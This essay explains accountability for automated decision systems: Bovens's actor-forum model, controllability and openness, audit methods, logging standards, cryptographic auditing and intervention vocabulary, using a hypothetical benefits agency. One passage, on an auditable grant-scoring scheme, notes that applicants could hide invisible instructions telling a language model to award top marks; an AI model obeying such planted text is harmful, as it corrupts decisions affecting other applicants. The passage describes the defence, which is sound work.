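# Controllability and Openness in the Accountability of Automated Decision Systems

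## What it means to hold an automated decision system to account

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and governments use them to select benefit claims and visa applications for refusal or further review. Some systems follow rules simple enough for a civil servant to write on a single page. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a primer for the Council of Europe, describe the output as an answer to a question. The answer can be a category, such as yes or no, or a point on a scale, such as a degree of creditworthiness.

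Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, separates full automation from mixed decision-making, in which software informs a human who makes the final decision, and describes the mixed kind as more common in the public sector. Anyone who examines a mixed decision needs to look at both how the software arrived at its output and what the human then did with it.

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a year, and its software scores each claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it is fraudulent or mistaken. The agency suspends payment on claims that score 0.7 or more. The provider is the company that built the software and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the agency. The overseer is a caseworker whom the agency assigns to monitor the system and intervene. An auditor examines the system's records, behaviour or internals against a stated standard, and may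 work for the agency or for an outside body such as a national audit office. The affected person is the claimant. The public, which rarely sees individual decisions, pays for the system and has an interest in all 10,000 of them.

### Bovens's model: an actor and a forum

"Accountability" is used loosely in everyday politics. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thought the word had become too loose to be useful in research, so he narrowed it to a specific social relation. Writers on algorithms now typically follow his definition, according to *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021).

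As Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it, accountability holds between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. The account itself usually goes through three stages:

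1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, with data on tasks, outcomes or procedures. After a failure it usually has to offer a justification as well.
2. The forum questions the actor, and can challenge both the adequacy of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation and include the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision, which matters a good deal when software is involved.

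Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum for a public body: elected representatives and others in politics, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and civic groups or citizens. They need different information. A court hearing one claimant's appeal needs the legal ground for that suspension, while an audit office wants the error rate across 10,000 claims. A claimants' association wants to know, in words its members can follow, what pushes a score over 0.7. The forums also differ in power, and Bovens leaves open whether civic groups and public panels count as full accountability forums, since they often cannot judge or sanction anybody.

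### What changes when software produces the decision

When a decision is automated, the accountable actor is still human. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automation as a human, who is capable of accountability, delegating a cognitive or decisional task to a machine that follows rules of computation. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, concludes that organisations are accountable for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even where nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reach their results. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* treats this as the mainstream view. Microsoft has suggested that AI systems might carry a kind of accountability of their own. It is hard to see how that would work under Bovens's definition, since a scoring model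 has no reputation or money to lose.

Delegating a decision to an automated system weakens the actor's ability to account for it. A caseworker who suspends a claim on their own judgement can explain why, but one who suspends it because of a score of 0.74 may only be able to say that the score was high. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for the public sector, calls this an accountability gap, because people can answer for their judgements and statistical models cannot. The organisation therefore has to make a person answerable for each decision.

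It is difficult to find the person who should answer for an automated decision. Bovens had already described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Software involves even more people, such as the engineers who trained the model and the officials who bought it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recounts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning in the 1990s that computerisation also obscures responsibility in other ways. People excuse bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products.

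Somebody also chose the figure of 0.7, and that choice settles more claims than any one caseworker does. It may have been made at a technical meeting that no senior official attended. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* argues that when many people jointly produce a system, it can be unclear who made the important design decisions. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, as courts and auditors often do. The forum then has somebody to hold liable, but it may still not learn what went wrong.

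Opacity also hinders accountability. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) distinguishes several types, which can combine. Companies conceal data and models to protect intellectual property. Machine reasoning may not match human reasoning. An organisation may also fail to realise that the steps around the model, such as gathering data or training caseworkers, matter for accountability, and so keep no record of them. All of these affect Bovens's first stage, and therefore the second, because a forum has trouble questioning conduct that the actor cannot describe.

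The third stage also changes. A caseworker can decide differently the day after a court finds their reasoning faulty, but a scoring model stays the same after the agency is fined until someone with the access and skill changes it.

### Controllability and openness

Controllability is the ability of a human to audit the system and to modify its decisions or the system itself. Auditing depends on evidence, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for logs that record the input data, the version of the algorithm and any human intervention for each decision. An override changes the decision in a single case, as when the caseworker lifts one suspension. A change to the system, such as a new threshold or a retrained model, affects every later claim. Different people often hold these powers, and the caseworker may have no say over the model while the provider's engineers may never see a claimant's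 file.

Openness means that people without technical expertise can find out the basis for the system's decisions. This includes claimants who want to know why their payments stopped, and journalists or members of parliament who want to know how the agency treats claims in general.

In Bovens's model, audit mainly serves the first two stages. It gives the agency accurate information to report and gives forums with technical staff a way to check the agency's answers. Openness serves the same two stages for forums without such staff, which are probably the majority. Modification serves the third stage because it is how a judgement against a decision takes effect. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a management theory paper, argues that accountability motivates people to avoid bad outcomes and control enables them to, so the two need to be aligned for both developers and users. For example, an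 overseer who is blamed for wrongful suspensions needs the power to lift them.

An agency could run a fully open and controllable automated decision system without having to account for it to any forum. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. He also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders and incentives that direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain anything.

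People easily confuse openness with open-source code. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) cite computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues' argument that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It is often unnecessary because experts have other techniques, such as reverse engineering, and it can be insufficient because code is sometimes very hard to analyse. A page of plain text on what raises a score would help the claimant at 0.74 far more than the code, which is close to useless to them.

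Transparency towards experts also differs from openness. If the agency lets a university team inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement, audit improves but the claimant learns nothing. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* makes the same distinction, with one principle calling for non-technical explanations for end-users and another calling for third parties to be able to probe and review the algorithm. The distinction matters politically to Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), who objects in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that accountability procedures for AI usually keep the debate among experts and interest groups, even though the systems settle disputes that concern whole political communities.

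### Other ways to divide accountability

Dividing accountability into controllability and openness is one of several working schemes, and the literature has not settled on any of them. The nearest precedent comes from outside computing. In a study of ICANN, the body that administers the internet's address directory, Koppell's *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) divided the concept into transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. Bovens criticised this scheme because each of the five is an umbrella term that researchers would have to define before they could measure it. The same criticism applies to any two-part scheme that leaves its parts vague.

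*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability requires an unbroken chain of responsible people from design to outcome, and explanations that non-technical people can follow. Auditability requires records and access that let others review how the team built the system and how it runs. Openness corresponds to the explanations that answerability requires, and auditability corresponds to the first half of controllability. The guide's scheme has the advantage of requiring a chain of responsible people, which openness and controllability do not guarantee. Neither of its components includes the power to change the system, though the guide discusses corrective measures elsewhere. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* puts that power near the centre of its "actionable accountability", which consists of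 auditing plus mitigation and is roughly equivalent to controllability.

Dawson (2023), in *The accountability of non-governmental actors in the digital sphere*, treats openness as one of four goods that digital accountability serves, alongside non-arbitrariness, effectiveness and publicness. Dawson also writes that accountability demands explanation but not control. This is mostly compatible with requiring controllability, because Dawson means that those who demand an account need not control the officials who give it, while controllability concerns whether the officials, or anyone, can control the software. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, takes nearly the opposite view and defines algorithmic accountability as controls that let the operator verify that a system acts as the operator intends, and correct harmful outcomes. That definition gives no role to the claimant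 or the public.

How much each property matters depends on the definition of accountability. Kacianka and Pretschner compare Bovens with the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who ties the right to sanction to a failure to inform or explain. Under Lindberg's definition, an agency that fully explains a wrongful suspension has met its duty of account, so accountability depends almost entirely on openness and audit. Under Bovens's definition, the forum also judges the suspension, and somebody must then be able to reverse it.

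Accountability also requires a standard against which the forum assesses conduct (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023, *Accountability in artificial intelligence*), and controllability and openness do not provide one. If the agency never said how many wrongful suspensions it would tolerate, an auditor who finds 200 can report the number but will struggle to say whether it amounts to a failure.

### The four combinations

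Suppose a claimant at the benefits agency scores 0.74 because one month's wages appear twice in the agency's data. What happens next depends on which properties the system has.

With both controllability and openness, the suspension letter states in plain words that the recorded income looks too high. The claimant sends a payslip, and the caseworker overrides the score. An auditor can use the logs to search for other claims with the same double entry, and the provider corrects the fault.

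If the system is controllable but not open, the claimant learns only that payment has stopped. An auditor may still find the double entry and have it fixed, perhaps sooner than a complaint would have. But the claimant, who would have known at once that the income figure was wrong, never sees it and so cannot point out the mistake. The agency also checks the system against its own intentions. If the 0.7 threshold is too harsh but the agency is content with it, nobody outside has the information to object.

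If the system is open but cannot be controlled, the claimant can understand the mistake and prove it, but the caseworker cannot override the score and the agency's contract does not allow it to alter the software. A court could order the agency to pay, and the agency could make the payment manually or stop using the system. Stopping use is the one crude form of control that most deployers keep. The explanation is also less reliable in this case, because without logs or tests nobody can confirm that the reasons in the letter are the ones that produced the score.

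If the system is neither controllable nor open, the claimant receives only a notice, the caseworker sees only a score, and the provider keeps the system's workings as a trade secret. Parliament can still summon the minister and demand a resignation, because the people involved remain answerable regardless of the software. But the duplicate wage entry stays in the file, and the next claim with the same error will also score above 0.7.

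## How people audit an automated decision system

Two auditors can judge the same system by different standards. At the hypothetical benefits agency, one might check whether the agency wrongly suspends more than 1% of claims. Another might check whether it suspends part-time workers more often than full-time workers whose claims are equally sound. The agency could pass one audit and fail the other, even though both auditors would study the same 10,000 claims.

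### From standard to remedy

The auditor first has to choose a standard. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper from a US think tank, distinguishes audits that confirm compliance with outside requirements, such as discrimination law, from audits that assure people that a system works as its owner represents it. In either case the auditor has to turn the standard into something measurable, and the choice of measure can decide the result. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* describes a US model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true, and when two groups reoffend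 at different rates, no imperfect model can be fair in both senses. An auditor who sees the data before choosing the measure can therefore choose the one that gives the verdict they want.

An outside auditor then needs the agency's permission to access the system, and the agency may need the provider's. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how a public body had automatically calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and protected it as intellectual property. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* advises organisations buying software to include contract terms that let them audit the supplier or compel it to hand over information.

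The auditor then tests the software or inspects its records and internals, and reports the findings. A useful report also states the standard, the access the auditor had and how they chose the cases, so that others can repeat the audit. Few auditors can order a remedy, so most depend on the agency's management, a regulator or a court to do it. Ideally, they test the system again afterwards, because a correction can introduce new faults.

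### What each kind of access can establish

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of access to a system. Transparency mechanisms disclose information about how an organisation built or uses the system. Inspectability mechanisms let a third party explore the system's behaviour. An auditor usually wants both, because a provider can publish an accuracy figure that the auditor can confirm only by testing the system.

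An auditor who can see only the software's outputs treats it as a black box. They can submit invented claims whose correct result they know and count the wrong answers, or pairs of claims that differ in a single field. If a claim scores 0.31 with one month's wages entered once and 0.74 with the same wages entered twice, the auditor has found a serious fault without reading any code. These tests show how the software treats the inputs the auditor thought of, but not why it treats them that way, how often the fault occurs in real claims, or what caseworkers do with the scores. The results could also be out of date within a week if the provider replaces the model.

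Logs also let the auditor examine real cases. The auditor can trace a particular suspension from the recorded income to the caseworker's confirmation, and count how many other claims contain the same double entry. But a log contains only what its designers chose to record. To find out what the claimant would have scored with the correct income, the auditor has to rerun the same version of the model.

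To look for causes, an auditor needs the model, the data and the design documents. Source code alone is a poor substitute because it can be hard to analyse and lacks much of what shaped the scores. Hauer and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system has two bodies of code, one that computes a statistical model from past cases and one that applies the finished model to new cases. The finished model depends on the training data, on settings that usually sit outside the code, and with some methods on the order in which the developers feed in the data. The measures of quality and fairness that developers use to decide when to stop training also tend to be absent from the code.

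Hauer and colleagues follow a system through eight phases, to which they attach mechanisms of both kinds:

- setting the requirements
- collecting data
- building the training set
- choosing a learning method
- training
- testing the result
- using the system
- evaluating it in use

Different people may be responsible for each phase, so the phases help an auditor work out whom to ask. Separating testing from evaluation in use also matters. A face recognition system that admits 50 employees to a well-lit office may pass every test and still, in most cases, be useless for finding suspects in street footage. The benefits agency has the same problem if the provider tested its software on another country's claimants.

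Giving auditors more access takes more staff time and exposes more trade secrets. Hauer and colleagues rate each mechanism as low or high cost so that lawmakers can judge which demands are proportionate to the risk. They present these ratings as rough estimates that will need refining for each sector, or even each system.

### Sampling decisions

An auditor with access to case files can seldom re-examine all of them. Suppose a fraction p of the agency's decisions are wrong and the auditor draws n files at random. Each file is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

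1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one error. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the 10,000 files. For the same chance of catching an error at a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a sample of roughly 3,000 files.

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 300 files has not shown that the system makes none. An error rate of 1% or more would probably have shown up in the sample, but a rate just below that would still mean almost 100 wrong decisions a year.

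A sample of this size also cannot rule out that the errors fall heavily on a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 claimants are seasonal workers and the software wrongly suspends 20 of them, the error rate for that group is 20%, but those errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 300 has about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a single case would hardly reveal the pattern. An auditor who suspects a problem with seasonal work can draw 14 files at random from that group alone and have a better than 95% chance of finding an error.

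The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises an error when reading the file. If the auditor misses half the errors, the 95% falls to about 78%. The auditor may also miss every error of a certain type. For example, an auditor who reads only the agency's own record of a claimant's income will judge a suspension correct when the record itself is wrong. And because the auditor judges decisions by the agency's rule, even a large sample cannot show whether 0.7 was a sensible threshold.

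### Records that make a review possible

An auditor investigating matters like the threshold needs records from long before the decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* calls a decision process "reviewable" if the people who run it keep enough records at every stage for others to assess both single decisions and the whole process. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than the decision's merits. The body must consider all relevant information, disregard irrelevant information, and not rely on factually wrong information, but it has no general duty to give reasons.

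A court can apply much of this to software without understanding how the model works. It can examine which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what the agency entered for this claimant. The duplicated wages would be a factual error in the input, which the court could establish without anyone explaining the score of 0.74.

The framework has four stages, and the table applies each of them to the benefits agency.

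| Stage | Records to keep | What an auditor of the benefits agency could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims and justification, impact assessments, tenders, contracts, due diligence on suppliers | Why the agency wanted a risk score, and whether it secured a right to audit the provider |
| Model building | Origin of the data, choice of variables and proxies, rejected alternatives, training settings, test results, definitions of fairness | Whether "risk" meant proven fraud or merely a past investigation |
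| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, software versions, what the screen showed, staff training, human actions, later consequences | Whether the caseworker saw the income figure, and what the suspension set off |
| Investigation | Earlier audits, their findings, remedial action, disclosures and their recipients | Whether someone had reported the double entry before |

Records of use have to capture what people did, because daily practice tends to drift from what manuals and workflow charts prescribe. For example, an agency may instruct caseworkers to read the whole file before they confirm a suspension, but its records may show that they confirm most suspensions within seconds.

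Recording everything takes a great deal of storage, overwhelms reviewers with material, and accumulates personal data that could leak or attract police interest. Patchy records can mislead reviewers, because a fault that shows up in a well-documented step may have started in an undocumented one. Under the framework, organisations should therefore work out in advance who will have to account to whom, and keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that audience. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow when an unforeseen failure has to be explained to people the organisation did not anticipate. The framework is also an untested proposal, so it is unclear how much more auditors would find with such records than without them.

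### A draft standard for logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

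This aim is narrower than reviewability. A benefits model that runs in the approved version, for the approved purpose, can still suspend the wrong people, and the definition does not mention claimants or their representatives among those who should be able to verify anything. Other parts of the draft go further and require the provider to identify hazardous situations, including interference with fundamental rights, and to decide from them how much to log. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify and attribute it. The retention period may matter more than anything else in the standard to a claimant who loses a home after a suspension and finds a lawyer a year later.

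The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, three things trigger logging under the standard: routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. Entries cover errors, how the system recovered from them, times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. The standard prescribes no fixed format, which makes it easier for providers to adopt but could make logs from different providers harder for an auditor to compare.

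CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European standard. It put the draft out for enquiry, the stage at which its members comment, on 28 May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard had by then reached its final draft. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, from which the logging draft takes its basic definition of traceability, is further along. The EU published the reference to it in its Official Journal in October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). Once a standard appears there, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. This gives the drafting committees considerable influence over what future auditors will find in the logs. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make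 the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Where a regulator with limited information should look

An auditor can have complete access to a decision system and still be unable to understand it. A lender's scoring model, for example, may combine more than 500 variables in ways that even its builders struggle to describe. One response is to require lenders to use models simple enough to read in full. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021, revised 2023), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess work out mathematically when this requirement is a good idea.

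Their model has a regulator and a lender with different aims. The lender wants the most accurate predictions on average. The regulator may also want smaller gaps in scores between ethnic groups, or may care mainly about accuracy in a recession. The regulator cannot take in the whole scoring function and sees only a simplified description of it, a linear regression of the scores on a few chosen variables. It sets conditions on this description, and the lender picks the scoring function it prefers among those that meet them. As a result, the lender obeys the regulator on the variables in the description and follows its own preferences everywhere else.

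The regulator could instead restrict the lender to those few variables. That removes every hidden distortion but throws away accuracy. Write f for the score the lender would ideally give an applicant, g for the score the regulator would ideally give, x for the chosen variables and b for the weights on them. If the two sides disagree about the right score for the same applicant, the regulator does better to allow complex models when

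min E[(f − g − b·x)²] < min E[(g − b·x)²]

where E is the average over applicants and b takes whatever values make each side smallest. The left side measures the part of the disagreement that the description fails to capture, and the right side the part of the regulator's own ideal score that a simple model cannot reproduce. Requiring simple models is therefore inefficient unless the disagreement is both large and hard to describe, or the ideal score is nearly simple to begin with. If the two sides agree about every applicant and merely care about different populations, a fully flexible model suits both, at least with plentiful data.

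The choice of variables in the description matters a lot. Standard explanation tools pick the variables that best summarise the model's overall behaviour, and Blattner and colleagues show in their 2021 draft how a lender can get past an audit that relies on them. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 30% of applicants use most of their available credit and that the lender earns high fees from them. The lender adds 7 points to these heavy users' scores and takes 3 points from everyone else's, which leaves the average score unchanged. If heavy use is unrelated to past default, the average scores of past defaulters and of other applicants also stay the same. A regulator that asks how past default affects the score, because past default explains most of the variation, would therefore miss the change, whereas comparing heavy users with light users would reveal a gap 10 points wider than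 it should be.

The researchers tested the idea by building a credit score and simulating the regulator with about 300,000 US credit files that had a card opened in 2012. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. An audit with the general description cut the gap to 0.9 points, and one that targeted the variables most related to minority status cut it to nearly zero, while the score remained a good predictor of repayment. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions much worse.

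These results rest on strong assumptions. In the version that yields the formula, the regulator knows the true distribution of the data, both sides judge scores by squared error, and the lender always complies with the conditions. To target its audit, the regulator must also know what kind of distortion the lender wants to introduce. If the lender wants to distort the scores in more ways than the description has room for, some distortion will remain. The model also covers conflicts of interest but not mistakes. Nobody at the benefits agency wanted wages to appear twice, so an auditor who thinks only about motives might never look for that error. It therefore makes sense to combine a targeted audit with a random sample.

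The argument against simple models is also limited to audits. In the paper's model, audit results stay private and applicants gain nothing from a score they can understand. A lawmaker who values openness for its own sake would give simplicity more weight, but the paper gives no guidance on how much more.

Blattner and colleagues think that a regulator generally should not rely only on punishing bad outcomes. Many defaults may mean that the lender distorted its model, or they may be the result of a recession. If the regulator punishes lenders in both cases, honest lenders will protect themselves by turning away risky applicants who would have repaid.

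### Auditing a system that stays secret

An organisation may have a decent reason to keep a system secret. For example, if claimants knew which entries lower a fraud score, some would change their claims to lower their scores. Cryptography allows an auditor, and to some extent the public, to check such a system without anyone publishing its workings.

The simplest tool is a commitment, which Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed for automated decisions in 2017. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same one. The benefits agency could commit to its model and threshold by publishing a hash of them in January. When a claimant appeals in June, the agency gives the files to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the published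 hash. A match shows that the agency has not changed its rules since January. Because someone could discover a threshold such as 0.7 by hashing every likely value, the agency adds a long random number before hashing and gives the auditor that number too.

A commitment fixes the rules but does not prove that the agency applied them. The auditor can rerun the claim, provided that the agency hands over the model and that the model gives the same answer each time. Remote attestation avoids the handover. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a scheme for a funding agency that uses a large language model to produce preliminary scores for a human panel. It works as follows:

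1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring criteria, instructions and supporting software.
2. The agency hashes each application as it arrives, strips out hidden text, hashes the cleaned version and keeps a report of anything suspicious. Applicants might otherwise slip in invisible instructions that tell the model to award top marks.
3. A sealed-off region of the processor, which even the machine's operator cannot read, loads the model and the criteria. The processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
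4. The model scores the application inside the sealed region, which then signs a bundle containing the scores, the time and all the hashes.
5. An auditor checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published list and the original application.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that the approved model processed the application and that nobody altered the scores afterwards, but no evidence that the scores are any good. A model that marks down applicants from lesser-known universities would pass every check, as would a foolish set of criteria. Bicakci clearly acknowledges this limit and the remaining need to trust the processor's manufacturer. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes itself, so Bicakci prefers an independent custodian.

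Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust hardware, because they prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the input. Bicakci considers that they still require too much computation for large language models. The sealed processor also adds overhead, which Bicakci leaves to agencies to measure.

Such a system is auditable but not open, because the applicant can learn that the agency followed its declared procedure, but the criteria stay secret.

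### False assurance

Critics of algorithm audits worry that a weak audit does more harm than none, because it lets an organisation claim credit for scrutiny it never faced. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing" and cites the outside assessments of privacy programmes that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles privacy cases with companies. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, which the Fund considers less rigorous than an audit against a third party's standard.

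Facebook's civil rights audit had a different problem: nobody could compel the company to adopt all of the auditors' proposals. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In 2020 the auditors published a critical 89-page report, in which they called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them.

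The German Marshall Fund responds to the critics by proposing that every audit specify who conducts it, what it covers, why it takes place and how the auditors work. Common standards would make audits comparable and make it harder for a company to pass by choosing an easy test. This addresses the Google case fairly well, since an outside standard might have exposed what the company's own goals concealed. It helps less with the Facebook case, where independent auditors found serious problems, because more precise terms of reference would not have forced the company to act on them. A regulator or court needs the authority to order changes, or the company has to bind itself in advance to make them.

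## How people change a decision or the system that made it

A court or regulator that finds fault with an automated decision can order a change that affects one person or many. The hypothetical benefits agency suspends payment on the 1,000 of the year's 10,000 claims that score at least 0.7, and 600 of those score at least 0.8. A caseworker who overrides one score restores payment to one claimant, while a manager who raises the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 restores it to 400, provided that the agency applies the new cut-off to claims it has already suspended.

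### Four kinds of modification

People can override one decision, change a rule or cut-off, retrain or replace the model, or suspend or withdraw the whole system. The table shows who typically holds each of these powers, though this varies a good deal between organisations.

| Modification | Who usually has the power | How quickly it acts | Whom it affects at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding one decision | Caseworker, supervisor or appeal body | Minutes, once someone has reviewed the file | One claimant |
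| Changing a rule or cut-off | Agency management, sometimes only through the provider | Minutes to enter, often weeks to approve | The 400 claimants between 0.7 and 0.8, and later claimants like them |
| Retraining or replacing the model | The provider's engineers | Weeks or months | Potentially all 10,000 claimants |
| Suspending or withdrawing the system | Senior management, a minister, a regulator or a court | Immediately, though a substitute takes longer | All claimants, and the staff who take over the work |

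Overrides are precise but slow when there are many cases. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 suspensions are wrong, and that 120 of those 200 claims score below 0.8. Caseworkers who reviewed every file without error would release only those 200 people, but at half an hour per file they would need 500 hours. Real caseworkers might also miss some of the errors. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 takes a single edit. It releases the 120 wrongly suspended claimants below 0.8, but also 280 whose suspensions were justified, and the other 80 wrongly suspended claimants stay suspended.

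An override can also leave the cause of the error in place. If a claimant's wages appear twice in the file and the caseworker only lifts the suspension, the software may well suspend the same person after the next scoring run. Deleting the duplicate and rescoring the claim would fix both the suspension and its cause. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats this kind of correction as a separate type of intervention, in which the user changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case only. The paper also lists two options that would suit the agency. A caseworker could reject a decision and let the software decide again when new information arrives, or a manager could test a new rule on a case before applying it to future ones.

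The effects of retraining a model are harder to predict than those of moving a cut-off, because retraining can raise some people's scores while lowering others'. Suppose the old model suspended 1,000 claims and the new one suspends 950, of which 850 were also suspended before. The new model lifts 150 suspensions and adds 100 for people who had been receiving their money. An agency that looked only at the totals might report that 50 fewer people have lost payment, so it needs to compare the two lists.

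Withdrawing the system stops new automated errors, but the 1,000 suspended claims stay suspended until someone deals with them. Staff also have to decide new claims. At half an hour each, 10,000 claims take 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time caseworkers.

### The vocabulary of an engineering standard

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, contains the most detailed published vocabulary for these interventions. The specification, also known as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for them to control it, and it must accept and execute their instructions. Software that shows a caseworker a score but offers no way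 to lift the suspension fails the second requirement. Adding a working override button would fix that, but if the score is unexplained, the software arguably still fails the first.

ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control. At the benefits agency, the caseworker is the controller for a single claim and a manager is the controller for the cut-off. The controller need not be human, so a second program that halts the scoring software when suspensions suddenly double would also count.

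A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. The agency's control points might include the button that lifts a suspension, the editable income field, the cut-off setting and the switch that stops all scoring. The span of control is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. To release one claimant, a caseworker needs the button and perhaps the income field. If every caseworker could also change the cut-off, the span would be far wider than that purpose requires, and a caseworker trying to help one claimant could release 400.

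Engagement of control is when a controller takes over a set of control points, and it can include a confirmation that they now hold them. For example, a caseworker might engage control by taking a claim from a queue. The screen then shows their name on the claim, and the software can no longer change its status. The caseworker disengages control by returning the claim. A transfer of control is the whole handover from one controller to another, such as from the software to the caseworker or from the caseworker to a supervisor.

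ISO/IEC specifies that transferring control does not entail applying it. An agency that refers every claim that scores above 0.7 to a human can therefore truthfully report 1,000 transfers of control even if all 1,000 suspensions stand.

The cost of control includes the resources the controller spends and the external effects of the intervention. For the caseworker who lifts a suspension, the resources are mostly time, and the effects include any money the agency later fails to recover. Transferring control also takes resources, such as the time needed to read an unfamiliar file. One stated purpose of the specification is to make transfers easy, with as little interruption as possible to the system and the person taking over. An agency can defeat this purpose without removing any control point, for instance by requiring three forms and a supervisor's signature for every override but nothing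 for a confirmation.

ISO/IEC also calls for tests of whether control works, and separates functional from non-functional testing. A functional test at the agency could lift the suspension on a dummy claim and check that the payment instruction reaches the bank. A non-functional test could measure how long this takes, and whether it still works when a manager releases 400 claims in one afternoon. The specification also provides for retrospective validation. The agency could check how many claimants received their money after last year's overrides. This would be a good test because the screen may show a claim as released while another program still blocks the payment. *Human-controllable AI* likewise requires that if a doctor disputes and revises a diagnosis made by medical software, the revised result takes effect.

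### Where the engineering picture fits badly

The vocabulary works well for describing office procedures. A claim moves between a few distinct states, such as paid, suspended and under review, and it is usually possible to say who can change its state and how. The vocabulary works less well for judging whether the claim is in the right state.

In engineering, control means comparing a system's actual output with the expected output and correcting any difference. ISO/IEC gives the example of an air conditioner, which works from the current and target temperatures. The caseworker has no known correct answer to compare the score with. To get one, they have to find out whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and the agency bought the software because finding out takes time. If the caseworker uses the score itself as the expected output, they will never see a difference to correct.

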